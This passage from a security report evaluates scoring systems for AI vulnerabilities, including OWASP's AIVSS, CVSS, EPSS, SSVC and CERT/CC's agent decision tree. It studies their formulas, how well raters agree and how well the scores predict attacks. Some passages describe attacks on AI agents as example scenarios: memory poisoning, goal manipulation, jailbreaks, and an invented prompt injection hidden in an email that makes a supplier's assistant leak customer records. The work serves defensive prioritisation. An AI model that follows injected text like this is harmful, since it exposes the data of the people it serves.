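Version 0.8 also reduces some of the score differences that version 0.5 produced. Several agents can replay one authorisation at the same time, so Aviv and colleagues raised the factor sum to 5.0 for deployments with multiple agents. That increased the score by 0.4 points under version 0.5 and would increase it by 0.1 under version 0.8.

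#### The prototype

Before version 0.5, OWASP had a prototype with a wider scope. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes a framework that focuses on language models and cloud services but can be applied to many kinds of AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, a copy of the project lead's code repository, the framework weighted base metrics at 0.25, AI-specific metrics at 0.45, and impact metrics at 0.30.

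Precize lists metrics that appear to come from this prototype, although it labels them version 0.5. They include model robustness (resistance to adversarial manipulation), data sensitivity, ethical implications and the importance of the decisions a model makes. A multiplier raised the score for more complex models.

Model robustness is directly relevant to evasion attacks, but version 0.8 has no equivalent. An image classifier with no tools, memory or natural-language instructions gets 0 for most of the ten factors, so its AIVSS score would be close to its CVSS score. Despite its name, the current system is in practice a scoring system for agents, and it adds little to CVSS for the classifiers discussed in earlier sections, including the software that reads lung scans.

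### A compressed scale

For a given agent and the same threat multiplier, the version 0.8 formula is a straight line. With a factor sum of 6.5 and the default multipliers, it reduces to

$$\text{AIVSS} = 6.305 + 0.3695 \times \text{CVSS}$$

The ten points of the CVSS scale are squeezed into the top 3.7. If an analyst rates the factors once for the whole agent, the formula can never change the order of that agent's flaws. It only moves them closer together and into higher bands. More capable agents have even less room:

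| Factor sum | AIVSS when CVSS is 0 | Lowest CVSS score that becomes High | Lowest CVSS score that becomes Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 8.0 | 7.8 | Any | 5.4 |
| 9.5 | 9.2 | Any | Any |

The orchestrating agent in OWASP's example had a factor sum of 9.5. Any flaw reported in that agent will score as Critical unless the analyst applies a lower threat multiplier or a mitigation factor.

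OWASP says the amplification can "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of flaws, and tells users to set priorities by AIVSS rather than by CVSS. Its own examples barely show this. Only cascading failures and identity impersonation change places, and their CVSS scores were just 0.3 points apart. (The two examples tied at 9.4 also separate slightly.)

The formula works better when the same flaw occurs in very different agents. Suppose a company's help assistant can only read documents, has every answer checked by a person, and has a factor sum of 2.5. OWASP's logging flaw, which has a CVSS score of 5.3, would score 6.4 in that assistant, compared with 8.3 in OWASP's example. That difference would be of some use to a company choosing which of two deployments to fix first.

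OWASP advises users to read scores by band. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, for example, meaningful because it crosses a boundary. It also warns against averaging scores, since they are ordinal. This is sensible advice about false precision, but it leaves users with less information. Seven of OWASP's ten examples fall in the same band, including an extortion attempt with a faked identity and the takeover of a system that controls every other agent. Reading by band also doesn't make the boundaries more reliable, as the half-point for self-modification showed.

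The severity bands come from CVSS. OWASP kept them for consistency, but says that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores. A team that has promised to fix Critical flaws within a week would have to treat many more flaws as urgent after switching to AIVSS, even though none had become more dangerous.

### Flaws that score above zero without doing harm

The formula adds part of the difference between a flaw's severity score and 10, so the least severe flaws gain the most when the other factors are equal. OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier", although the formula doesn't multiply the severity score. Two of the official examples have the same factor sum of 7.5. In one, an employee poisons a public relations agent's memory and the agent leaks company data. In the other, malware feeds false readings to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent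 shuts off a city's water. The first gains 3.1 points and the second 2.3, because the first started lower.

Filling the gap keeps the sum from exceeding 10, while a true multiplier would need a cap. But a multiplier would leave a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 at 0, which makes sense if there is nothing to amplify. Under version 0.8, such a flaw gets 6.3 in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5. OWASP's reporting format accepts a CVSS score of 0, and the procedure makes no exception for it.

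This affects jailbreaks in particular. As explained in the section on impacts, a jailbreak that yields only harmful text can reasonably score 0 under CVSS. AIVSS would raise the score to 6.3, but that number would describe only the agent. Every such jailbreak would get the same score, however dangerous its text, and so would a harmless quirk that nobody would call a vulnerability.

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP considers the deployment the main source of risk. It says the operator should constrain the agent by restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight, and that patching the flaw alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk".

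In the goal manipulation example, a patch that removed all the harm and brought the CVSS score to 0 would lower the AIVSS score only from 7.1 to 6.3. Removing the agent's long-term memory and its ability to change its goals, without a patch, would lower the factor sum to 4.5 and the AIVSS score to 5.5.

However, a large uplift is weak evidence that the deployment is dangerous, because a low CVSS score also produces a large uplift by leaving more room below the maximum of 10. In the same agent, a flaw scoring 2.1 gains 5.0 points and one scoring 9.3 gains 0.4, yet the operator has equally good reason to restrict the agent in both cases. The factor sum alone would be a more direct basis for the advice.

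### Unreliable behaviour counts in both directions

An agent whose behavior varies from run to run is often harder to attack reliably. This can lower the CVSS score, because the vulnerability may be rated as having High attack complexity or Present attack requirements. In AIVSS, however, the same variation raises the non-determinism rating, which increases the uplift.

In the goal manipulation example, OWASP rates attack complexity High partly because the attack needs "trial-and-error". If the assistant behaved identically every time and the attack always worked, complexity would be Low, the CVSS score would be 5.1, and non-determinism would be 0. The table compares these two cases and a third, in which an attack causes a High loss of integrity in a much more capable agent.

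| Attack | CVSS | Non-determinism | Sum of the other nine factors | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal manipulation, reliable | 5.1 | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Goal manipulation, unreliable | 2.1 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| High loss of integrity, reliable | 8.7 | 0 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| High loss of integrity, unreliable | 8.2 | 1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

In the first pair, a three-point difference in CVSS shrinks to 0.6. In the second pair, the unreliable attack scores higher than the reliable one.

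Unpredictability is arguably a risk, because a tester may run an agent a hundred times without seeing a failure that appears on the next run, and an operator can't easily rule out behaviour that has never occurred. It affects how confident people can be in the agent, whereas the CVSS metrics concern how easily an attacker succeeds. A single score combines the two, and neither AIVSS nor CVSS includes a measured success rate that could separate them.

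### Rating the agent or rating the attack

OWASP defines the factors as characteristics of the agent. A rating of 0 means that the agent "does not possess this characteristic". In the examples, however, OWASP often gives 0 because a characteristic has no bearing on the attack:

- For the compromised library, language gets 0 because the attack is in code, whether or not the agent takes instructions in natural language.
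- For identity impersonation, persistence gets 0 because a single faked conversation doesn't require memory.
- For goal manipulation, tools gets 0 because tool access isn't relevant to the scenario.

Elsewhere, the rating describes the attack itself. The compromised library gets 1 for opacity because the attacker has made it look like the genuine one, but the rubric bases opacity on whether people can trace the agent's decisions. In the impersonation example, the factors describe the agent the attacker uses to deceive and extort a chief executive. It isn't clear which vulnerable product the score applies to.

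The two readings can produce different severity ratings. If the agents in the logging example take instructions in natural language and respond to broad signals, rating them by the traits they possess would raise the factor sum from 6.5 to 8.5 and the score from 8.3 (High) to 9.2 (Critical).

OWASP calls AARS "vulnerability-specific", which supports rating each factor by its relevance to the flaw. This reading makes more sense, because an agent's memory can't amplify a flaw that has nothing to do with memory. Aviv and colleagues adopted it explicitly, giving 0 to any factor that didn't apply to the attack path and counting non-determinism only when a language model's decision helps the attacker succeed. But rating by relevance takes more judgement, and analysts would have to rate the factors again for each flaw.

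It also makes double counting more likely. When analysts assess subsequent systems in CVSS, OWASP tells them to include everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The factors for tools and multi-agent interaction then raise the uplift for the same reason. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems leads to High impacts on subsequent systems and also contributes to ratings of 1 for both factors. The effect is small there because only 0.6 points remain above the CVSS score of 9.4, but it would be larger for a flaw that starts in the Medium band.

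None of the ten factors accounts for who could get hurt, so an agent that controls a water supply and one that manages a company's software servers could have identical ratings. CVSS v4.0 covers this with its environmental Safety value, but AIVSS starts from the base score, which can't include that value. The table of contents of AIVSS version 0.5 lists a section on using AIVSS with the full set of what OWASP then called CVSS contextual metrics. Version 0.8 has no such section.

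### Mitigation and the 6.7 ceiling

Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which limits it to 6.7 at most, near the top of the Medium band. Partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which rules out a Critical rating. The tool misuse example falls from 9.9 to 8.2 with partial mitigation and to 6.6 with strong mitigation. The score of 6.6 is below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes CVSS as the "baseline risk floor".

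Mitigation can also reverse priorities in questionable ways. With strong mitigation, the attack on the water supply scores 6.1, a point less than an unmitigated attack that makes an assistant give inaccurate results. This ranking could be defensible if the mitigation nearly always works. But the reduction is the same whether the mitigation makes an attack less likely or limits the damage, and regardless of how bad a rare failure would be.

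It is difficult to decide whether mitigation for a language model is partial or strong. Anthropic's probes, for example, stopped most of the stronger attacker's attempts on Claude Opus 5, but the attacker still broke every scenario. A vendor could cite the validated reduction to claim strong mitigation, while a customer could cite the broken scenarios to call it partial or weak. For a finding near the top of the scale, the resulting scores differ by up to 3.3 points.

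OWASP says that 0.67 is a provisional value, which it chose by consensus and intends to calibrate as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It didn't set the factor lower because, it says, no mitigation can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. However, the discount may already be too large for the most severe flaws, since a strongly mitigated finding can never be rated High unless OWASP raises the value to about 0.70.

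### Evaluations by contributors and outsiders

OWASP's supporting evidence includes a December 2025 survey in which the project's contributors ranked access control violations as the most severe of the ten risks, closely followed by interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. Cascading failures and untraceable actions ranked lower. The order differs in the scored examples, where goal manipulation comes last and cascading failures fifth.

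The mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because each example covers only one scenario and OWASP chose a mild one for goal manipulation. But the survey doesn't validate the formula either. OWASP calls it an "external validation signal", although the respondents helped write the framework. The average ratings of the ten risks also spanned only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for a score with many interdependent factors, but it could equally mean that the respondents disagreed and their ratings averaged out.

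The most substantial independent use is the payment protocol study, in which Aviv and colleagues found that eight of 48 threats reached the High band in at least one type of deployment. Eight raters from universities and industry each rated 15 threats from a sample of 25. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors without calculating a score, so the test measured their judgement rather than their arithmetic. The resulting severity band matched the original in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

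That is encouraging for version 0.5, but averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, which makes it easier for raters to land in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the study's chance-corrected measures of agreement, was 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters also had extra rules for non-determinism and self-modification that OWASP's rubric lacks. No one appears to have repeated the test with the version 0.8 formula, which would put many of the same threats in different bands.

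Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, gives a more sceptical view from the security company Spektion, which decided not to use AIVSS. Westcott argues that few organisations know an agent's design well enough to assign the ratings. Its developers do, but many of the ratings depend on how a customer deploys the agent. This objection is persuasive for products such as Copilot, whose customers can't inspect how the assistant makes decisions or what it records.

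Westcott also argues that the scores would go out of date too quickly. OpenAI's coding tool Codex had 555 releases between January and mid-July 2026. If three in every 100 changed the risk, a customer would have to rescore a single flaw at least 15 times in about six months. The 3% is an illustrative assumption and may be too high, since a release would alter the result only if it changed the CVSS score, the mitigation, or the level of one of ten coarse ratings. Spektion also sells a competing approach, which monitors how software behaves while it runs.

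AIVSS doesn't need a published CVE record, contrary to one of Westcott's criticisms. An analyst can score any flaw under CVSS v4.0 first, and none of OWASP's ten examples has a CVE identifier. Not needing a record is an advantage for failures that CNAs decline to accept, though the resulting score has no official standing.

### Other numeric scores for AI

Few other scoring systems rate individual AI flaws as AIVSS does. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a composite risk score for AI systems in operation. It credits CVSS with showing the value of structured sub-scores and calibrated weights, but criticises it for lacking modifiers for AI-specific risks and for not following a system through its life cycle. Because *CORTEX* scores a whole system, it would be more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model than for comparing two reported flaws.

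*Graph of Effort* (2025) also aims to supplement CVSS, but it estimates how much effort an attacker would need to exploit a flaw with the help of AI, whether or not the flaw is in an AI system. An analyst scores each step of an attack by adding three components. The lowest score is the overall result, because one step that AI makes easy can expose the whole flaw. The method assumes an attacker with unlimited resources and full knowledge of the flaw.

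The PyTorch flaw could get a worse rating under *Graph of Effort* if AI tools made it easier to attack, even if PyTorch itself hadn't changed. AIVSS builds a similar concern into its default threat multiplier of 0.97, but it applies the same value to every flaw with a known exploit, while *Graph of Effort* assesses which steps AI makes easier. The draft jailbreak scale that Anthropic is developing with other companies comes closer to scoring a model's own failures, because it rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, which AIVSS doesn't measure.

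## Whether scores agree, predict attacks and set priorities

A vulnerability score can fail in three ways, whichever formula produces it. Two analysts may score the same flaw differently. They may agree on a score that has little to do with which flaws attackers exploit. Or the score may predict attacks well but still lead a security team to fix the wrong system first, because it doesn't account for what each system does.

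### Agreement between raters

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of people using CVSS. The researchers recruited 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years of scoring experience. Each person scored four of eight flaws under version 3.1. The study concentrated on three metrics that experts had called contentious and that need little knowledge of the product. The last column of the table shows Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when raters fully agree and 0 when they agree no more than random answers would.

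| Flaw | Metric | How raters split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page attacks Chrome | Attack Vector | Network about 70%, Local 30% | 0.33 |
| Malicious PDF attacks Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local about 60%, Network 40% | 0.21 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 76%, None 24% | 0.25 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 58%, None 42% | 0.02 |
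| Five of the flaws | Scope | Unchanged about 60%, Changed 40% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Stored cross-site scripting is the closest of these to an attack on an AI assistant. The attacker plants a script on a website, and it runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. FIRST's examples count opening the page as user interaction, but 42% of raters chose None for user interaction. FIRST has published no example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise a poisoned email, and analysts will probably split similarly over whether that counts as user interaction.

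Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before. The descriptions were the same, but 68% of these participants put at least one flaw in a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed band.

Years of experience made no difference to how often raters chose the value in FIRST's documentation. Raters who consulted the documentation while scoring chose that value more often, but about 30% of raters had never read it. This supports the idea behind the MITRE rubric that better guidance can reduce disagreement. The study probably overstates disagreement on a typical flaw, since the researchers picked metrics known to be contentious. However, they excluded attack complexity and the impact metrics as too dependent on context, and these are the hardest metrics to score for trained models.

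*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared published scores for the 44,180 CVEs, up to January 2025, that both a CNA and the NVD had scored under version 3.1. For 73% of CNAs, the median record differed from the NVD's in at least one metric. Most disagreements were about attack complexity, user interaction and impact. When scores differed, vendors' scores were about 1.2 points higher, relative to the NVD's, than those of other CNAs. This does not support the suspicion that vendors play down their own flaws more than others do.

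They also looked for flaws that one organisation had described in identical words but scored differently. Microsoft had 159 groups of CVEs with the same description, weakness class and product, and its vectors differed within 75 of them. The NVD's vectors differed within 62 of 159 groups. The two Copilot flaws with almost the same description and scores 2.2 points apart are therefore not unusual for Microsoft. The different scores are not necessarily errors, because a vendor may use a template for descriptions and know more than it publishes.

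Some disagreement between organisations is also legitimate. A company that ships software with extra protections switched on can reasonably give a flaw a lower score than the original developer. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement has improved since 2025, but future figures may overstate agreement because the NVD no longer routinely adds a second score. When the researchers counted CVEs without an NVD score as agreements, the share of CNAs with a typical difference fell from 73% to 48%, although no ratings had changed.

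Both studies concern software in general, and neither tested how raters score a jailbreak or an evasion attack. The only published test of rater agreement for an AI-specific score appears to be the payment protocol study, in which Aviv and colleagues had eight raters apply AIVSS version 0.5. Pairs of raters chose metric values that led to the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure that gives partial credit for neighbouring bands, was 0.98.

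Those numbers are much better than the ones for CVSS, but raters can agree on a band more easily than on every metric. The questionnaire also told them which deployment to assume for each threat. Different assumptions about deployment caused the whole two-point spread in scores for the PyTorch flaw, so specifying the deployment removes a large source of disagreement. All the threats also came from one protocol. The test shows that experts with clear instructions can reproduce AIVSS bands for a well-described system, but a customer would need to know more than that about another company's product.

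### Arithmetic on ordered categories

Even if every rater chose the same values, the formula might combine them badly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have argued since 2018 that CVSS does arithmetic on categories that only have an order, and *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) presents the criticism in a journal. The ratings None, Low and High show that High is worse than Low but not by how much, so the weights 0, 0.22 and 0.56 add information that the analyst never supplied. The researchers also consider the version 3 formula unjustified, both empirically and theoretically.

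The choice of weights can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. Suppose one attack on an online model causes only a High loss of confidentiality, while another causes a Low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Both have the highest exploitability values and Unchanged scope.

| Weight for Low | One High impact | Three Low impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (official) | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

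Either weight respects the order of None, Low and High, but the flaws change places.

The finished scores have the same problem. The prioritisation tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* warns that the distance from 2.0 to 5.0 isn't the same as the distance from 4.0 to 7.0, so it sorts scores without adding or multiplying them. The main AIVSS formula does both, even though OWASP calls AIVSS scores ordinal. Suppose one flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 5.0, and a milder flaw scores 4.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 7.0. With the default multipliers, AIVSS gives them 7.9 and 8.1, so the milder flaw ranks first. If the milder flaw's CVSS score were 3.0, the CVSS order would be the same, but its AIVSS score would be 7.8 and it would rank second.

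The people who maintain CVSS reply that the formula only has to reproduce expert judgement. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, the critic Jonathan Spring and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does. Twelve members of the CVSS special interest group judged the relative severity of the 66 vectors that cover 90% of flaws in the NVD, and a voting procedure merged their judgements into one set. The researchers then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that were fully consistent with the merged judgements. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

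This is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary. It also shows that small differences mean little, since the 0.2 points between the two flaws above are well within the largest error. But it shows only that the formula matches its maintainers' opinions, which may be wrong. The maintainers judged abstract vectors, so the result doesn't show whether they would rank a stolen model and a leaked password the same way.

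Version 4.0 goes further by ranking its 270 sets according to experts' comparisons. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the adjustments within a set should be no larger than the uncertainty in that ranking. This largely answers the objection for anyone who uses the scores to sort flaws, but it doesn't justify averaging the scores or, as AIVSS does, subtracting them from 10.

The Carnegie Mellon group also complained that too many organisations used base scores to determine their own risk, TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports. FIRST's guides warn against this too, but 56% of the users Wunder and colleagues surveyed said that CVSS was part of their risk assessments.

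### Predicting attacks

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, about 1.4% of the CVEs recorded in 2026 according to the security firm VulnCheck. Severity is therefore a poor guide to what attackers will do, even if every exploited flaw is severe. For example, a team might have 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will use 14. If all 14 have high scores, but so do 30% of the rest, about 310 flaws have high scores and over 95% of those will never be attacked.

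EPSS is a machine learning model that recalculates daily the probability that each CVE will be exploited in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that EPSS's inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in the description, the CVSS metrics, online mentions and whether exploit code is public. EPSS doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would do or account for an organisation's defences.

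Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system to 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's regular security updates. The systems agreed very little on which flaws mattered most. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that CISA later listed as exploited had reached an EPSS probability of 50% beforehand. The researchers conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation.

That conclusion is too harsh, because 50% in 30 days is a very high bar. A flaw with a steady 10% chance of exploitation in each 30-day period has about a 72% chance of being exploited within a year, yet its EPSS score never comes near 50%. A fairer test would check whether attackers exploited about a tenth of the flaws that EPSS scored at around 10% in the 30 days after scoring. The result is still a useful warning to teams that wait for a high EPSS score before acting.

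The same study found that CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* reports no correlation between CVSS scores and exploitation. The studies used different data, and even the more favourable result doesn't help a team choose among hundreds of high-scoring flaws.

#### Exploitation of flaws in AI products

Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors. It found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or about 53. Expel defines exploitation much more loosely than VulnCheck, whose rate is about a third as high. Expel counts demonstration code and EPSS scores as evidence, as well as news of real attacks and entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Its counting is also rough. It gives LangChain, a library for building applications on language models,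 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another, and it lists a flaw in a separate security scanner under an AI gateway.

The kinds of flaw are more informative than the rate. Expel lists 30 flaws to fix first across nine of the ten products it profiles, including missing login checks, command injection, unsafe file paths and SQL injection. It labels none of them as evasion, poisoning or a jailbreak. Some can start with a prompt injection, but the damage comes from a program running untrusted text.

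The clearest case is Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents. Two of its flaws had EPSS probabilities of nearly 100%, and CISA added one of them, CVE-2026-33017, to its catalogue on 25 March 2026. Both flaws let an attacker run code without logging in, which CVSS can describe without any AI extension.

Lists of exploited CVEs are poor evidence of how often attackers target models, because few model failures get a CVE. Attacks on models can also be harder to detect. Security tools can recognise the traffic of a known software exploit, but a prompt injection may look like an ordinary email. EPSS is trained on detected attacks, so if these go unnoticed, it will probably underestimate the risk of exploitation.

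No one appears to have published a test of whether any AI-specific score, including AIVSS, predicts attacks. For a basic test, analysts could score flaws in AI products using the information available on the day each flaw was published. A year later, they could check whether the exploited flaws had higher AIVSS scores than the rest, and whether AIVSS separated the two groups better than CVSS did. If a few percent of flaws are exploited, they would need a sample of at least several hundred to get more than a handful of exploited ones.

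### A prompt injection in the SSVC tree

SSVC produces a decision instead of a score. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder et al., 2021) describes version 2.0, which has separate decision trees for different stakeholders because a company that writes a patch faces a different choice from one that installs it. CISA's own tree, for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, has four decision points.

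In an invented case, an electricity supplier has an AI assistant that answers customers' emails without human review. A researcher publishes text that, when hidden in an email, makes the assistant include other customers' account details in its reply. The attack works with about one email in five.

| Decision point | Values | Answer here | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, Public proof of concept, Active | Public proof of concept | The text is public, but nobody has reported an attack |
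| Automatable | No, Yes | Yes | A script can send the emails, and the assistant reads them by itself |
| Technical Impact | Partial, Total | Partial | The attacker gets some records and limited control |
| Mission and Well-Being | Low, Medium, High | Medium | The assistant supports an essential service, and a leak could do material harm to customers |

The last answer comes from a smaller table that combines how much the organisation's essential work depends on the system with how badly the public could be harmed. Irreversible harm to the public always makes the answer High.

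These answers lead to Track, the least urgent of CISA's four outcomes. The supplier should fix the flaw on its normal update schedule and check for new information. The outcomes above it are Track*, which adds closer monitoring, Attend, which means fixing the flaw sooner than usual and involving supervisors, and Act, which means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders. Two of the answers could easily change:

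| | Mission and Well-Being: Medium | Mission and Well-Being: High |
|---|---|---|
| Public proof of concept | Track | Attend |
| Active exploitation | Attend | Act |

Under CVSS version 3.1, the same flaw would score 7.5 with Low attack complexity or 5.9 with High, and an analyst could defend either value for an attack that works one time in five. CISA's decision tree avoids this disagreement because none of its decision points covers reliability. It would therefore give the same result for an attack that works every time, and the supplier would have to consider the success rate separately.

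Analysts can also disagree about how to apply the SSVC tree. If the assistant read an email only when an employee asked it to, for example, they could differ on whether the attack was automatable. CISA changed its rating of EchoLeak's technical impact from partial to total within days. No one appears to have compared how well raters agree on SSVC and on CVSS for flaws in AI systems.

### A decision tree for agents

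CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft that adapts SSVC to AI agents. It has the same name as OWASP's system but no formula. It keeps the decision point on exploitation and replaces the others with two new ones:

- Agentic Impact Level: Copilot for an assistant under close human oversight, Specialist for an agent with significant autonomy in one field, or Prime Mover for one with broad autonomy that can direct other systems.
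- Systemic Impact: Contained, Significant or Critical, depending on what the agent can affect.

The outcomes are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle (sooner than the next regular update) and Immediate.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* describes three further questions that an organisation can use to work out the first of these. They cover how much the agent can do by itself, how far its surroundings influence it, and how predictable and traceable its behaviour is. The electricity supplier's assistant would probably get the middle answer to all three, which would make it a Specialist. With a public proof of concept and Significant systemic impact, the outcome is Out-of-Cycle. If attackers start to use the flaw, the outcome becomes Immediate.

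If the supplier instead had an employee approve every reply and kept full logs, the assistant would be a Copilot and the outcome would drop to Scheduled. This is a practical strength of the draft, because the supplier can see what it would gain by restricting the assistant while waiting for a fix that may never be complete.

CISA's tree puts the same flaw on the normal update schedule, so two systems can disagree even when neither calculates a score. The draft is stricter overall. Of its 27 combinations of answers, 19 lead to Out-of-Cycle or Immediate and only one leads to Defer.

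A more serious weakness is that the draft contains very little about the flaw itself. CERT/CC advises organisations to assess the Agentic Impact Level once for a whole system and again after major changes. That saves work, but if an organisation also rates Systemic Impact by everything the agent can reach, two flaws in the same agent can differ only in exploitation. If exploitation is also the same, a flaw that leaks one customer's name would get the same outcome as one that leaks every account. Keeping Technical Impact from CISA's tree would help distinguish them.

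Unpredictability can also have too much influence on an agent's classification. An agent with little power to act, no memory between sessions and no outside influences is classed as a Specialist if its behaviour is hard to trace, although CERT/CC defines a Specialist as having significant autonomy.

*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* also avoids arithmetic, but its method gives a worse result. It sorts flaws first by whether someone has confirmed an OWASP risk factor in the agent, then by CVSS severity. A Low flaw in an agent with a confirmed factor therefore comes before a Critical flaw in an agent that nobody has evaluated.

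### Decision trees and numeric scores

The main advantage of a decision tree is that it makes people answer questions a vendor can't answer for them. A vendor doesn't know whether a hospital or a marketing department will use its assistant. CVSS can account for this through its environmental metrics, but organisations often leave them out. Only 55% of the users in Wunder and colleagues' survey used the optional scores at work.

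Decision trees also make it harder to choose inputs to get a desired result, or at least make it easier to notice when someone does. One survey participant admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector just to get a Low score. Someone can cheat the same way with SSVC, but a manager can spot a false answer among four more easily than they can check a score of 3.8.

Numerical scores are better than CISA's outcomes for contracts and for comparing products. A customer can require a supplier to fix every flaw that scores above 9.0 within a week, and the payment card industry's limit of 4.0 works similarly. Neither rule would work with CISA's outcomes, because the supplier would need each customer's answers to know its deadline. Two customers can also get different outcomes for the same flaw, which is sensible for deciding what to fix but unhelpful for comparing products.

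Numerical scores also rank flaws more finely than categories do. SSVC has only four outcomes, which can leave a team with a long list of flaws that all need the same action. In one case, it put 47 of 56 attacks on language models in its most urgent category. CVSS has a hundred possible scores, but it is less of an improvement than that number suggests. Koscinski and colleagues found that severity bands also left too many flaws in each group, and the order within a band often depends on differences smaller than the formula's error.

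Decision trees can be largely automated too, which weakens the argument that automation requires numeric scores. CISA publishes its answers on exploitation, automatability and technical impact with many CVE records, so software can fill in three of the four decision points. An organisation can answer the fourth once for each of its systems. CVSS version 4.0 is also closer to a decision tree than earlier versions were. CERT/CC models the version 4.0 MacroVectors as a decision table, with the choices for each group of metrics as inputs and a severity rating as the output.

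For flaws in AI systems, the two methods work best together. The vendor can publish the CVSS vector, which records how the attack works and provides a score that contracts can cite. The customer can then use a decision tree to choose a response, starting with what its assistant is allowed to read, send and change. No published study appears to have tested whether this combination, or any AI-specific score, helps security teams fix AI flaws in a better order.
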